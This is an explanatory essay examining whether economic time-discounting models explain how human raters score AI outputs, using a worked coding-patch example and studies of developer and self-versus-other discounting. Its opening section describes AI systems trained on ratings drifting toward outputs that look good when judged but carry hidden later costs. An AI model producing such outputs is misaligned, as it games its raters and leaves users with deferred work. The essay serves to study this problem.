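# Do models of time discounting describe how people rate AI outputs?

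## What does a rater judge, and what does a discounting model describe?

Time discounting is the tendency to value an outcome less because it comes later. Economists and psychologists have studied it mostly by asking people to choose between outcomes whose sizes and dates they know, such as $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and then fitting formulas to the answers. One pattern in those answers is present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate outcomes relative to all later ones.

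The idea applies to AI because developers train many AI systems on the judgements of raters. A rater is anyone who scores an AI output or picks the better of two, whether a paid annotator, a user or a code reviewer. Some outputs have drawbacks that appear only after the rater has judged them. For example, a program can pass its tests today but take many extra hours to maintain next year. Raters underweight such a drawback if it affects their rating less than its size warrants. Training on their ratings then pushes AI systems towards outputs that look good when rated but cause problems later.

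Even a perfectly patient rater can underweight a cost, because they don't know it exists or don't think of it while rating. Present bias is therefore only one possible explanation for underweighting, though an appealing one, since it has been studied in decades of experiments and economists already have formulas for it. Whether a discounting model fits depends on what a rater does and on what economists built these models to describe.

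### From a pick to a reward model

The usual procedure, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, starts with a prompt and two finished answers. A rater picks the answer they prefer or, in some versions, declares a tie. (In other set-ups the rater sees a single output and gives it a score.) Developers collect many such picks and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people prefer. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The standard link between picks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, every output has a hidden strength p above zero, and the chance that a judge prefers output A to output B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, turns this into:

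P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward model's predicted chance that a rater picks one output over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding 100 points to both scores doesn't change these chances, which is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

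*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the formula as a model of a noisy labeller, someone who usually but not always picks the output with the higher score. One known limit, raised in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), is that no set of scores can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For deferred costs, a harder question is what the score r includes. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, it represents whatever aspects of the response the rater is using. If maintenance never influences anyone's choice, nothing in the data lowers a score because of it.

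### Two patches

Suppose an AI coding assistant writes two patches (small changes to a program) for the same bug, and a rater has to pick one. Patch A is ready now but causes 10 extra hours of maintenance in a year. Patch B takes the user 2 more hours now and causes no extra maintenance. The patches are otherwise equally good.

A rater who wants the least total work and counts every hour equally picks Patch B, which takes 2 hours instead of 10. The rater would pick Patch A only if they gave its later hours a weight below 0.2, because 10 × 0.2 = 2. Each discounting model supplies a weight for work one year away, so it predicts a choice of A if that weight is below 0.2 and B if it is above.

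### Three formulas for the weight of the future

The oldest of the formulas in common use is exponential discounting, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937 in a five-page article. An outcome t periods away gets the weight

D(t) = δ^t, where δ = 1 / (1 + ρ)

and ρ is the discount rate per period. With a yearly δ of 0.95, each year of delay takes 5% off whatever value is left. Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a long critical review of the field, put the model's success down largely to its simplicity and its likeness to compound interest. Nobody had shown that it was true.

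Since the formula shrinks value by the same proportion every period, moving two outcomes later by the same amount can never change which one a person prefers. The formula fails here, because someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and also prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. An exponential discounter can't do both, since choosing $100 now requires a daily δ below 100/110, about 0.909, while choosing $110 in 31 days requires a daily δ above it. Frederick and colleagues cite several experiments that found such preference reversals in people, and a couple that found them in pigeons.

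In the human experiments they cite, participants stated both preferences at the same time, so the researchers didn't observe anyone changing their mind as the date approached. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) describes an experiment in which people did. Read and van Leeuwen asked people after lunch to choose a snack for delivery a week later, and 26% chose an unhealthy one. When the day came and the researchers let them choose again, 70% chose an unhealthy one.

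People's discount rates also vary with the length of the delay. In 1981, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need at a later date to find it as attractive as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply average annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. An exponential discounter would have the same rate at every delay.

Hyperbolic discounting handles both findings with a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens:

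D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

A larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 0.2 per day, chosen to make the effect easy to see, tomorrow's $110 is worth 110/1.2, or about $92, so the person takes the $100 now. When the $100 is 30 days away, it is worth 100/7, or about $14.30, and the $110 a day later is worth 110/7.2, or about $15.30, so the person waits. Any k above 0.1 per day produces this reversal for these two amounts.

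Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also known as the beta-delta model, gets the same result with a single early drop:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = β × δ^t for every later t

Present bias means that β is below 1. If β is 0.7, a person values $110 tomorrow at $77 today and so prefers $100 now. (δ is so close to 1 over a day that we can ignore it.) If both payments are moved back a month, β reduces them by the same proportion, to $77 and $70, and the person prefers the $110. Ericson and Laibson illustrate the model with exercise that costs 8 units of discomfort now and brings 10 units of health later. With β at 0.7, the later benefit is worth only 7 units today, so the person doesn't exercise. The same person would commit to exercising tomorrow, because the cost and benefit are then both in the future and 10 is more than 8.

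The case for declining discount rates has a weakness. Daniel Read measured discounting over 24 months and over the three eight-month periods within them. The rates were roughly equal across the three periods, with no decline over time, but together the periods produced more discounting than the undivided 24 months. People seem to discount more per month over short intervals, whenever those intervals begin. That would produce Thaler's pattern even if people gave no special weight to the present, although it would not explain the snack results.

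### What the formulas give for the patches

| Assumption about the rater | Weight on a cost one year away | The 10 hours count as | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1 | 10 hours | B |
| Exponential, yearly δ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5 hours | B |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, yearly δ = 0.95 | 0.665 | 6.65 hours | B |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.013 per day | 0.174 | 1.74 hours | A |
| Cost unseen | 0 | 0 hours | A |

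The two formulas that economists and psychologists adopted to explain the same reversal give different results for the patches. They can look similar over a day, but over a year the hyperbolic curve keeps falling, while the quasi-hyperbolic weight drops once and then barely changes.

Present bias in the strict, beta-delta sense can hardly explain a pick of A, because with δ at 0.95, β would have to be below 0.21. The estimates that Ericson and Laibson review include 0.4 to 0.5 for job seekers on low and moderate wages, 0.52 for thirsty people choosing when to get juice, 0.91 to 0.94 for the food consumption of pensioners short of cash, and 0.97 for money in one laboratory experiment. Even at β = 0.4, the maintenance counts as 3.8 hours, and B is still better by a comfortable margin.

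The hyperbolic row needs more suspicion because its values depend on k, and the figure of 0.013 comes from research with money questionnaires. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives it for human controls, for comparison with the much lower rates found in language models. One widely used questionnaire has 27 items, each a choice between a small immediate sum and a larger delayed one, and the researcher works out k from the pattern of choices. For example, in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999), 56 people with heroin addiction and 60 controls chose between $11 to $80 now and $25 to $85 after a delay of one week to six months, with a one-in-six chance of receiving one of the rewards they had picked. The addicted group's rates were on average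 twice those of the controls.

Patch A wins narrowly at k = 0.013, since B wins if k is below 0.011. At k = 0.013, A wins only if the maintenance is more than 308 days away. The longest delay in the 1999 experiment was six months, and at that delay the 10 hours still count as about 3, so B wins. Choosing A therefore depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the delays in that experiment.

Other samples would give different answers. The healthy controls in *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine* had a mean k of 0.045, with a standard deviation just as large. If that is also a rate per day, the 10 hours become 34 minutes. A trial protocol, *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management*, gives a typical range for k of 0 to 0.5, which is wide enough to cover nearly any choice a rater could make.

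Answers about a delay of exactly one year give the weight without a curve. Thaler's respondents were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 and $350, and between $3,000 and $4,000. The implied weights are 0.25, 0.71 and 0.75. The weight depends a lot on the size of the sum, but all three are above 0.2 and so favour B.

Maintenance is also a loss, while these questions concern gains. When Thaler asked people what they would pay to postpone a traffic fine, the implied discount rates were much lower than for gains, and Frederick and colleagues report that in many studies a substantial share of people preferred to take a loss immediately rather than delay it. That pushes further towards B. There is also a deeper mismatch, because the models describe how people discount pleasures and pains according to when they experience them, and people may treat an hour of work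 differently from a sum of money.

At the strengths of discounting found in most of these studies, a rater would still value patch B more than patch A. So "people discount the future" doesn't sufficiently explain a choice of A, though a rater who discounts steeply enough could still make that choice from impatience alone.

### Discounting without impatience

A person may also give little weight to a later drawback for reasons other than their attitude to time. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty about whether it will happen and expected changes in taste. They reserve "time preference" for the preference for immediate over delayed utility, so a person with no time preference can still discount heavily for other reasons.

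In the patch example, suppose the rater thinks there is an 85% chance that the team will scrap the program before the year is out. The expected maintenance is then 1.5 hours, and A is the sensible pick. The rater who picks it isn't impatient and, if 85% is a fair estimate, isn't underweighting anything either. Ericson and Laibson show with formulas that a perfectly patient person will discount a future reward exponentially if it faces a constant risk of disappearing. If the person doesn't know how large that risk is, the discount rate will decline with the delay, much as in the hyperbolic model, because a reward that has survived for a long time probably faced a low risk all along.

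Early writers on the subject kept such motives separate. In 1834, the Scottish economist John Rae listed both the uncertainty of life and the excitement of a pleasure within reach. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk added in 1889 that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants, leaving out "all those wants that never come to mind at all". Samuelson's model combined the whole list into one number. The number is useful for prediction, but someone who fits ρ, k or β to a set of choices measures only how much less the future counted. Ericson and Laibson note that temptation, risk, distorted perception of time and poor foresight can produce much the same behaviour as present bias.

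Böhm-Bawerk's remark about wants that never come to mind is close to the main alternatives to discounting as explanations of ratings. One is missing knowledge, where the rater could not name the deferred work even if asked, perhaps because they have never had to maintain code like patch A. Another is inattention, where the rater could name it if asked but does not consider it while rating. The last is salience, or how much a feature stands out. The two hours of visible unfinished work in patch B may strongly affect the rating simply because they are easy to see, while the 10 hours in patch A are barely visible on the screen.

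Raters who don't know about the maintenance or don't pay attention to it give it a weight of zero, as in the bottom row of the table. Salience could produce any weight, including 0.174. A single pick of A could come from any of these causes or from steep discounting. Counting picks doesn't distinguish them either, because nobody knows how many points an hour of work is worth. If each hour that a rater takes into account lowers a patch's score by one point, then under the Bradley–Terry formula raters with k = 0.013 would pick A 56% of the time, and raters who never see the maintenance would pick it 88% of the time. But if an hour lowers the score by only 0.13 points, raters who never see the maintenance would also pick A 56% of the time.

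## How does rating an output differ from choosing between dated outcomes?

The discounting models could be used to compare the two patches only because the example gave the hours of work and the date. Raters normally get neither. One group of researchers gave working developers a choice about code and time with the terms written out, and their study is the closest thing to a test of these models on programmers.

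### Five days of work

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save work today and make later changes harder. In *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019) questioned 33 developers at two Greek software companies. Each developer imagined managing a project that was ahead of schedule and choosing between two ways to spend the coming week, each taking five person-days. Option 1 was to build a feature planned for the next round of work. Option 2 was to integrate a new library (a package of ready-made code), which would add no new functionality but had a 60% chance of saving some number of person-days "over the duration of the project". The developers filled in that number, giving "the smallest number of days that would make you prefer Option 2".

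Researchers call this a matching task because the respondent supplies the value that makes two options equally attractive. The developers answered first for a one-year project alone, then for a list of projects lasting 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 years.

The break-even answer is 8.3 days, since a 60% chance of saving 8.3 days saves five days on average. But developers defined breaking even in different ways. One wanted an expected saving of six days, one more than the library would take, and so asked for 10. Another wanted the expected saving to cover the library, the postponed feature and the project's five-day lead, a total of 15 days, and so asked for 25. Neither calculation takes into account when the savings would arrive.

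Becker and colleagues turned the answers into a yearly discount rate:

rate = ln(F/P) / t

P is the answer for the one-year project, F is the answer for a longer one, and t is the number of extra years. A developer who asks for 10 days in a one-year project and 20 days in a two-year project has a rate of ln(2)/1, or 0.69. Someone who gives the same answer for both has a rate of zero.

The median annual discount rate was about 0.7 for two-year projects and 0.4 for five-year projects, and the curves for the two companies were almost identical. These rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.7 means that developers required twice as many saved days in a two-year project as in a one-year project, and a saved day lost half its value over the extra year. At a rate of 0.4, they required about five times as many days in a five-year project as in a one-year project. Individual answers ranged from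 1 to 80 days, and three of the 23 developers at one company didn't discount at all.

### The replication

Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, gave the same questionnaire to 129 people in six countries, mostly professionals but including 13 students. Their answers ranged from 1 to 700 days. The median discount rate was again positive and again fell as projects got longer.

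This time the researchers also computed the area under a curve for each person. The curve starts at 1 for the one-year project. At every other project length its height is P/F, so if someone goes from 10 days to 20, the height there is 0.5. A larger area means less discounting.

This area was related to breadth of experience, but not to age, years of work experience, training or how "agile" the person's team was. Breadth was the number of kinds of work a person had been responsible for, out of seven, such as testing, architecture and maintenance. The median area was 2.46 for people with narrow experience, 4.26 for the middle group and 9 for people with broad experience.

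Fagerholm and colleagues conclude that broad experience goes with less discounting. Their own measure supports a stronger statement. The horizontal axis runs from year 1 to year 10, so a person who gives the same answer at every length has a flat curve of height 1 and width 9, and therefore an area of 9. At least half of the broadly experienced group showed no discounting overall. (An area of 9 could also come from a curve that rises above 1 and then falls below it, but a flat line is the obvious way to get exactly 9.)

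The statistical evidence for the difference is moderate. If breadth had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.0207). But the researchers tested five background factors, and the usual correction for five tests requires a p-value below 0.01.

*It's About Time*, a later study by Fagerholm, De los Ríos and colleagues, repeated the task in person with employees of companies in Colombia, Greece and Sweden. Of the 50 people in the analysis, 18 discounted the future, 21 were indifferent to project length and 11 tended the other way, asking for less in longer projects. So most showed no discounting overall, although the task was designed to bring it out.

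### Project length is a poor stand-in for a date

The questionnaire varies how long the project lasts but doesn't specify when the savings arrive. If the library saves effort at a steady pace, extending the project from one year to two delays the average saved day by only six months. If most of the savings come in the first few months, extending the project hardly changes the delay. The formula adds a full year of delay in both cases.

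The models' predictions depend heavily on the missing date. For a developer who asks for 10 days in a one-year project, the table shows how many days the models predict they should ask for in longer ones. It uses the discount rates from the patch example and assumes that savings arrive at a steady pace unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Rule | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-hyperbolic, any β, yearly δ = 0.95 | 10.3 days | 11.1 days | 12.5 days |
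| Hyperbolic, k = 0.013 per day | 14.9 days | 27.2 days | 45.1 days |
| Hyperbolic, same k, all savings on the last day | 18.3 days | 43.0 days | 84.3 days |
| Same number of days for every project year | 20 days | 50 days | 100 days |
| Implied by the median rates in the first study | about 20 days | about 50 days | no figure given |

The quasi-hyperbolic model's predictions are far from the medians, and adjusting β can't fix that. Present bias (β) shrinks every later saving by the same factor, so it raises P and F in the same proportion and drops out of F/P. With β at 0.7, the break-even answer would rise from 8.3 days to about 11.9, and by the same proportion at every project length. The discount rates in these studies therefore provide no information about present bias in the strict sense, even though it is the usual explanation for why programmers take shortcuts.

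Steep hyperbolic discounting fits better, especially if the developer imagines all the savings coming on the project's last day, but a rule with no discounting fits best. A developer who wants the library to save 10 days for every year of the project will ask for 10 days over one year, 20 over two and 50 over five. The resulting rates are 0.69 at two years and 0.40 at five, the same as the medians.

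At least one developer reasoned this way, explaining that the library had to make up for the time spent on it plus the feature's five days "at least over every year". People might follow such a rule because they judge an investment by its yearly return, or because they feel that saving 10 days is respectable in a one-year project but trivial in a ten-year one.

The replication contains a similar coincidence. Under the days-per-year rule, the curve has heights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/10, and joining those points with straight lines gives an area of 2.43. The participant whom Fagerholm and colleagues chose to illustrate the measure has the same area under their curve, and 2.43 is also the median for the German respondents. The narrow-experience group's median is very close, at 2.46. Many other curves have an area near 2.43, so this doesn't prove that people used the rule. The answers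 are public in the *Dataset and replication package for Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (2019), so anyone could count how many rise in exact proportion to project length.

Becker and colleagues noticed that some developers seemed to read the savings in the blank as yearly. Suppose two developers both want the library to save them 10 days per project year. One writes the totals, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and appears to discount steeply. The other writes 10 every time, meaning 10 a year, and appears not to discount at all. The result on breadth of experience could then partly reflect how people filled in the blank, if the narrowly experienced group tended to give totals and the broadly experienced group tended to give yearly figures. It could equally reflect a real difference in patience or foresight, and we can't tell which from the areas alone.

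The stated 60% didn't fully control people's beliefs about risk either. Some developers wrote that investing in a library is safer in a longer project, which is true in practice but contradicts the scenario. Becker and colleagues argue that they largely dealt with this by multiplying every answer by 0.6 before computing the rate. This can't help, because the 0.6 appears in both F and P and cancels out.

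Both papers show that many developers demand much more from a long-term investment when the project is longer. They conclude only that people behave *as if* they discount, and they list other possible reasons for the pattern, including a distorted sense of how long the projects last and sensible responses to staff turnover. Inferring impatience from the pattern requires assumptions that don't come from the questionnaire.

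### What a rater doesn't get

Despite its problems, the library question gives people far more information than a rating task does. In a guide to measuring time preference, Cheung (2024) lists the decisions a researcher has to make beforehand, including which model of time preference, delays and incentives to use and how to elicit answers. Someone who collects ratings of AI outputs usually makes none of these decisions, because they aren't trying to measure time preference.

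| Condition | Money now or later | Library questionnaire | Rating a finished output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the later outcome | Stated | Project length only | Usually unstated |
| Size of the later outcome | Stated, or asked for | Asked for | Usually unstated |
| Probability | Usually presented as certain | 60% | Usually unstated |
| Trade-off over time | Put to the person | Put to the person | The rater has to find it |
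| Response | Choice or matching | Matching | Pick or score |

A discounting model needs a delay to calculate an outcome's weight. With k at 0.013 per day, the model predicts that someone will pick Patch A if the maintenance is due in a year, but Patch B if it is due in six months. A rater who reads a patch on a screen isn't given a due date for the maintenance, and if they have one in mind, the person fitting the model doesn't know it. That person has to make up a date, which then determines which patch the model predicts for the same k.

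The rater also has to guess how much work the patch will cause. Suppose a perfectly patient rater, who gives later hours the same weight as present ones, expects A to need 1.5 hours of maintenance when the true figure is 10. They pick A because 1.5 hours is less than the 2 hours it saves now. An analyst who knows the true figure and assumes the rater knew it too will conclude that the rater gave each later hour a weight below 0.2, when the actual weight was 1. This can't happen in a money questionnaire, because the researcher and the respondent see the same amounts.

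Becker and colleagues stated a 60% chance because people add their own allowance for risk when nobody gives them one. Real projects seldom come with such a figure. In the interviews for the later study, Fagerholm and colleagues repeatedly heard that developers lack numbers for both effort and chances of success. A junior developer in Sweden said the invented scenario was almost better than what their team usually had to go on. The researchers distinguish uncertainty, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where people have only a vague idea of them, and they found a lot of ambiguity in everyday software decisions. Some people avoid ambiguous options and others are drawn to them. A rater's attitude to ambiguity, rather than their discount rate, could therefore determine whether they penalise a patch with unclear consequences or let it pass.

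In the library question, developers read that they were weighing five days now against savings later, and the second part stated that only the timeframe differed between the questions. A rater is typically asked which answer is better. To turn that into a choice over time, they would have to notice that Patch A causes later work and that Patch B avoids it in exchange for two hours now, then weigh one against the other. Decision researchers distinguish between choice and judgement. Fagerholm and colleagues define a choice as a selection from distinct options, while judgement is broader and includes working out what the options are. Discounting models start from options that have already been worked out.

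Even a rater who can see the maintenance figure may not know how to judge it. Christopher Hsee, a psychologist who studies decisions, compared joint evaluation, where people see two options side by side, with separate evaluation, where they see only one. In his dictionary example, one dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, and the other has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who see both will pay more for the larger dictionary, but when each person sees only one, those shown the intact dictionary will pay more. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but a torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect. Hsee calls this evaluability, meaning that people give little weight to a feature that is hard to judge on its own until they can compare options.

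Ten hours of maintenance, like the number of entries, can be hard to judge alone. A rater who scores only Patch A may not know whether 10 hours is normal for such a fix, but can easily tell that a failed test or an unfinished function is bad. If the rater also sees Patch B, with a maintenance figure of zero, A's 10 hours become easy to judge. Evaluability therefore predicts that the figure will matter more in a side-by-side comparison than in a single score. Discounting predicts no such change, since the hours and the date are the same in both formats. The comparison helps only if the rater is shown the maintenance figures.

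The library studies have a related weakness, because each rate they report combines a separate evaluation with a joint one. Developers gave the one-year answer, P, on its own, but gave the longer answers in a list where they could compare project lengths. The researchers asked for P separately so that thoughts of other timeframes wouldn't affect the baseline. But a list in which only the number of years changes can prompt people to change their answers too. Developers answered the one-year question again within the list, which would have been a useful check, but the analysis left that answer out.

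### Picks, scores and matching answers

The last row of the table matters because people's priorities change with the form of the response. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found that people gave more weight to the most important attribute when they chose between options than in matching, where they filled in a value that made the options equal. Psychologists call this the prominence effect.

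With the patches, a matching question would be "How many hours of later maintenance would make Patch A exactly as good as Patch B?" If a rater answers four, then two hours now equal four hours later, so each later hour has a weight of 0.5. If the same rater then sees a version of Patch A with five hours of maintenance, those hours count as 2.5, which is more than two, so the rater should pick B. But they may well pick A anyway if having a finished patch matters most to them. An analyst who sees only the pick will infer a weight below 0.4, and may report that the rater is more impatient than they are. For a rater who cares most about maintainability, the analyst would make the opposite error and overstate their patience.

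People can weigh the same attributes differently when they rate options than when they choose between them. In the experiments reported in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people judged pairs of options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. They favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when they chose between the two or judged how strongly they preferred one. They favoured it less often when they used rating scales, and least often in matching and when they put a money value on each option. A rater could therefore appear to have different discount rates when choosing between outputs, scoring them and answering a questionnaire, even if their attitude to the future stayed the same.

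Discount rates from money questionnaires also depend on how the question is asked. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research by Hardisty and others, who found lower discount rates with matching than with choice, and higher rates when the list of options included extreme ones. This pattern suggests that a rater's picks would show more discounting than the matching answers in the library study. But it comes from choices between dated outcomes, and raters' priorities might differ, so it isn't clear whether the picks would show more discounting or less.

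The response scale can also change how much weight people give each fact. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky gave 77 students two facts about each of 12 large companies: its market value in dollars the year before and its rank in profits. Half the students predicted each company's next market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank in market value. Both groups were predicting the same thing from the same facts, but the earlier dollar value carried 64% of the weight for students who answered in dollars and 32% for those who answered in ranks. The researchers attribute this to people giving more weight to a fact when it is in the same form as the answer.

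Slovic and colleagues describe how people's preferences can depend on the way they are asked for them. Offered a choice between a 35/36 chance of $4 and an 11/36 chance of $16, most people choose the safer bet. Asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most put a higher price on the riskier one, apparently because prices draw attention to the payoffs. Slovic and colleagues also report support for this principle in an experiment on time preferences. This suggests that the wording of a rating question could affect how much AI raters weigh later maintenance work. An estimate of maintenance hours fits a question about total hours of work better than it fits a quality score from 1 to 10, so raters might give it more weight when asked about hours. These studies didn't test this with code, so it remains a guess.

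### Could the model still fit?

A defender of discounting models could reasonably reply that economists don't claim people multiply by a discount factor in their heads. If raters lower their scores less for problems that arise later, and a formula describes how much less, then the formula is useful whatever the raters were thinking, and someone training a reward model may care only about the scores.

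A close fit is weak evidence of impatience, because a model of impatience can fit a person who may have none. For the developer who wants 10 days per project year, the curve has a height of 1/N in an N-year project. This is exactly the hyperbolic formula with k equal to 1 per year and the delay counted from the end of year one.

The hyperbola no longer fits answers produced by the days-per-year rule when the timing of the savings changes but the project's length doesn't. If the developer is told that all the savings from a five-year project will arrive at the end of year five, rather than by the end of year one, the hyperbola predicts that they will ask for five times as much. Under the days-per-year rule, they ask for 50 days in both cases.

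Ratings need the same treatment. Suppose that a rater's score for a patch falls by

drop = a × q × h × D(t)

where a is the number of points an hour of work is worth, h is the number of hours the rater expects, q is the chance they give it of happening, and D(t) is the discount weight. Someone who looks at a single drop can't tell these four apart. If the rater sees the same stated cost at two different dates, and their a, h and q stay the same, dividing one drop by the other leaves only the ratio of the discount weights.

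Each model predicts a specific value for that ratio. When the maintenance moves from one year away to two, the drop in rating should shrink to 95% of its former size under exponential or quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a yearly δ of 0.95, and to 55% under hyperbolic discounting with a daily k of 0.013. The drop should stay the same for a rater who, whenever they think of the maintenance, gives an hour of it the same weight regardless of its date. A rater who never considers maintenance shows no drop at either date, so the ratio can't be computed.

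Testing for present bias requires one of the two costs to fall in the present, because β cancels when both fall in the future, as it did in the library study. If β is 0.7, an hour of work next week should lower the score by about 70% as much as an hour of work today. Work due today may be easier to see on the screen, so the researcher would have to make both costs equally visible before attributing the difference to β.

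A discounting model that passed these checks would be worth using even if no rater had ever thought about time in its terms. The value of k that fits a rater's picks would also have to predict the same rater's scores and their answers to dated choices about the same work. If it doesn't, k describes only that one set of picks.

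## Does a rater's own impatience matter when someone else bears the cost?

The patch calculations assumed that the rater would do all the work. That fits a developer who asks an AI assistant for a patch, rates it and then maintains the program. But a paid annotator who compares the same two patches will never work on the program, and a code reviewer may leave the maintenance to colleagues.

Present bias concerns the chooser's own experience. Ericson and Laibson define people as present-focused if they are more likely to choose something that feels good immediately than if all its consequences were delayed by the same amount. Putting off an unpleasant task also counts as feeling good. Neither patch gives the annotator any pleasure or extra work, so changing when the consequences occur does not affect the annotator.

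### The user, who does all the work

A user who rates the patches and then lives with the result faces the standard present-bias choice between spending 2 hours of their own time now and 10 hours later. To predict which they will choose, we need an estimate of β for work, but most estimates come from experiments with money.

Impatience is awkward to measure with money. The economist Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1928 that anyone who can borrow and lend at some interest rate should value future money at that rate, however impatient they are for pleasures. In an experiment, someone who wants a treat today can choose the larger, later payment and buy the treat with their savings. Economists call this arbitrage, and it could hide present bias. People can't save or borrow tedious work as they can money, so experiments with effort should be less open to this problem.

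Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) found present bias for effort but not for money. Participants in the effort part divided tedious tasks between two dates, once in advance and again when the earlier date arrived, so the researchers could see whether they then postponed more of the work. *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?* (Kölle and Wenner, 2021) reports the resulting estimate of β as 0.888 and cites a meta-analysis that puts the average for effort experiments of this type at 0.88 to 0.91. In the money part, 86% of choices put everything on a single date, compared with 31% in the effort part. People would choose a single date for money if they were simply looking for the best return.

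Arbitrage is only part of the explanation, though. In *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022) report a five-week experiment with 697 high-school students from relatively poor families in China. The students divided money, healthy food and unhealthy food between two dates three weeks apart, choosing once a week before the earlier date and again on that date. If arbitrage were hiding a real present bias, the bias should have appeared for food but not for money. It appeared for both, with a β of 0.65 for money, 0.69 for healthy food and 0.71 for unhealthy food. These figures come from a fitted model and look more dramatic than the behaviour. When the earlier date arrived, the median student allocated 4% more money and 2% more food to it than when choosing in advance.

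Cheung and colleagues also point out that effort experiments have their own weakness. The experimenter knows how many tasks a participant puts off, but not what the participant does with the time this frees. A participant who spends it on homework or a paid job hasn't gained any leisure.

None of this changes the user's pick. All these estimates are far above 0.21, the β below which the patch calculations favoured A.

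### The annotator, who does none of it

Both the 2 hours and the 10 hours are a stranger's time, not the annotator's. In several experiments, people have made this kind of choice for someone else.

*What Is for Me Is Not for You* (Albrecht, Volz and colleagues, 2011) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which people chose between sooner and later rewards for themselves and for another person. Brain areas associated with reward responded to immediate rewards for the participant but not to immediate rewards for the other person. People also chose more patiently for the other person. This fits the idea that present bias comes from temptation, which people don't feel on a stranger's behalf.

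However, someone can wait longer for every reward and still give extra weight to whatever is available today, so more patience overall doesn't imply less present bias. Kölle and Wenner note that the imaging experiment found no difference in present bias across the whole group, and they designed their own experiment to measure it.

In the experiment, 240 people came to a laboratory in Cologne once a week for three weeks. Each task was to convert an eight-letter string into numbers using a code table, which took a little over half a minute. In week 1, participants divided tasks between week 2 and week 3. They could have up to 50 tasks in week 2, and each task they accepted in week 3 reduced that number by between half a task and two tasks. In week 2 they made the same decisions again, without a reminder of their earlier answers. Each person decided both for themselves and for another participant,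 and the researchers picked one decision at random to carry out, so any decision could lead to real work.

| Who would do the work | Tasks put in week 2, decided in week 1 | Tasks put in week 2, decided in week 2 | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person deciding | 23.85 | 22.73 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Another participant | 23.35 | 23.05 | about 0.97 |

People postponed some of their own work when the time came to do it, but hardly postponed other people's. The β for other people's work was not statistically distinguishable from 1 and differed significantly from the β for people's own work. Carelessness about a stranger's workload doesn't seem to explain the gap. People should have assigned fewer tasks to week 2 when each week 3 task replaced more week 2 tasks, and 92% of choices for others followed that pattern, compared with 95% of the choices people made for themselves.

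On this evidence an annotator has less present bias about the user's work than the user has, which makes B an even clearer pick.

De Oliveira and Jacobson (2020) found contrary evidence in *(Im)patience by Proxy*. They recruited 220 people in pairs of friends at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Participants had to split up to an hour of deliberately pointless typing between that day and a session six weeks later. Each person chose for themselves and for either their friend or a stranger. The 110 who knew nothing about the other person's preferences put off more of the other person's work than their own, giving others 2.1 fewer minutes of typing that day than they gave themselves. The gap was 1.4 minutes for friends and 2.8 for strangers.

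The two results can both be right. Everyone in the Massachusetts experiment made their choices on the first work day, so the experiment can't distinguish present bias from patience in general, and De Oliveira and Jacobson didn't design it to. The participants also didn't tend to put off their own work. When each minute of work now saved them exactly one minute of work later, they put about 39 of their own 60 minutes in the first session, perhaps because they didn't know how busy they would be in six weeks.

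De Oliveira and Jacobson think people were trying to choose what the other person would want, but misjudged it. In a survey, participants tended to say others were less patient than themselves. When participants in a second round of the experiment first saw how patient the other person claimed to be, the gap for friends fell from about 1.4 minutes to zero, while the gap for strangers fell only from 2.8 to 2.5 minutes. Neither change was statistically significant, so mistaken beliefs are a plausible explanation but still need a stronger test.

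The wider literature is just as mixed. De Oliveira and Jacobson cite experiments in which people were more patient with money when choosing for others or for a charity, and two in which they were equally patient for themselves and for a spouse or stranger. In *Making decisions for oneself and others*, Wang, Hao and colleagues found that people were less patient when choosing for a complete stranger.

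Some of the disagreement could come from noise. Suppose that people have the same attitude to time whether they choose for themselves or for a stranger, but answer half of the questions about the stranger at random because they care less about the result. Someone who picks the later reward 30% of the time for themselves will then pick it 40% of the time for the stranger and look more patient, while someone who picks it 70% of the time for themselves will drop to 60% and look less patient.

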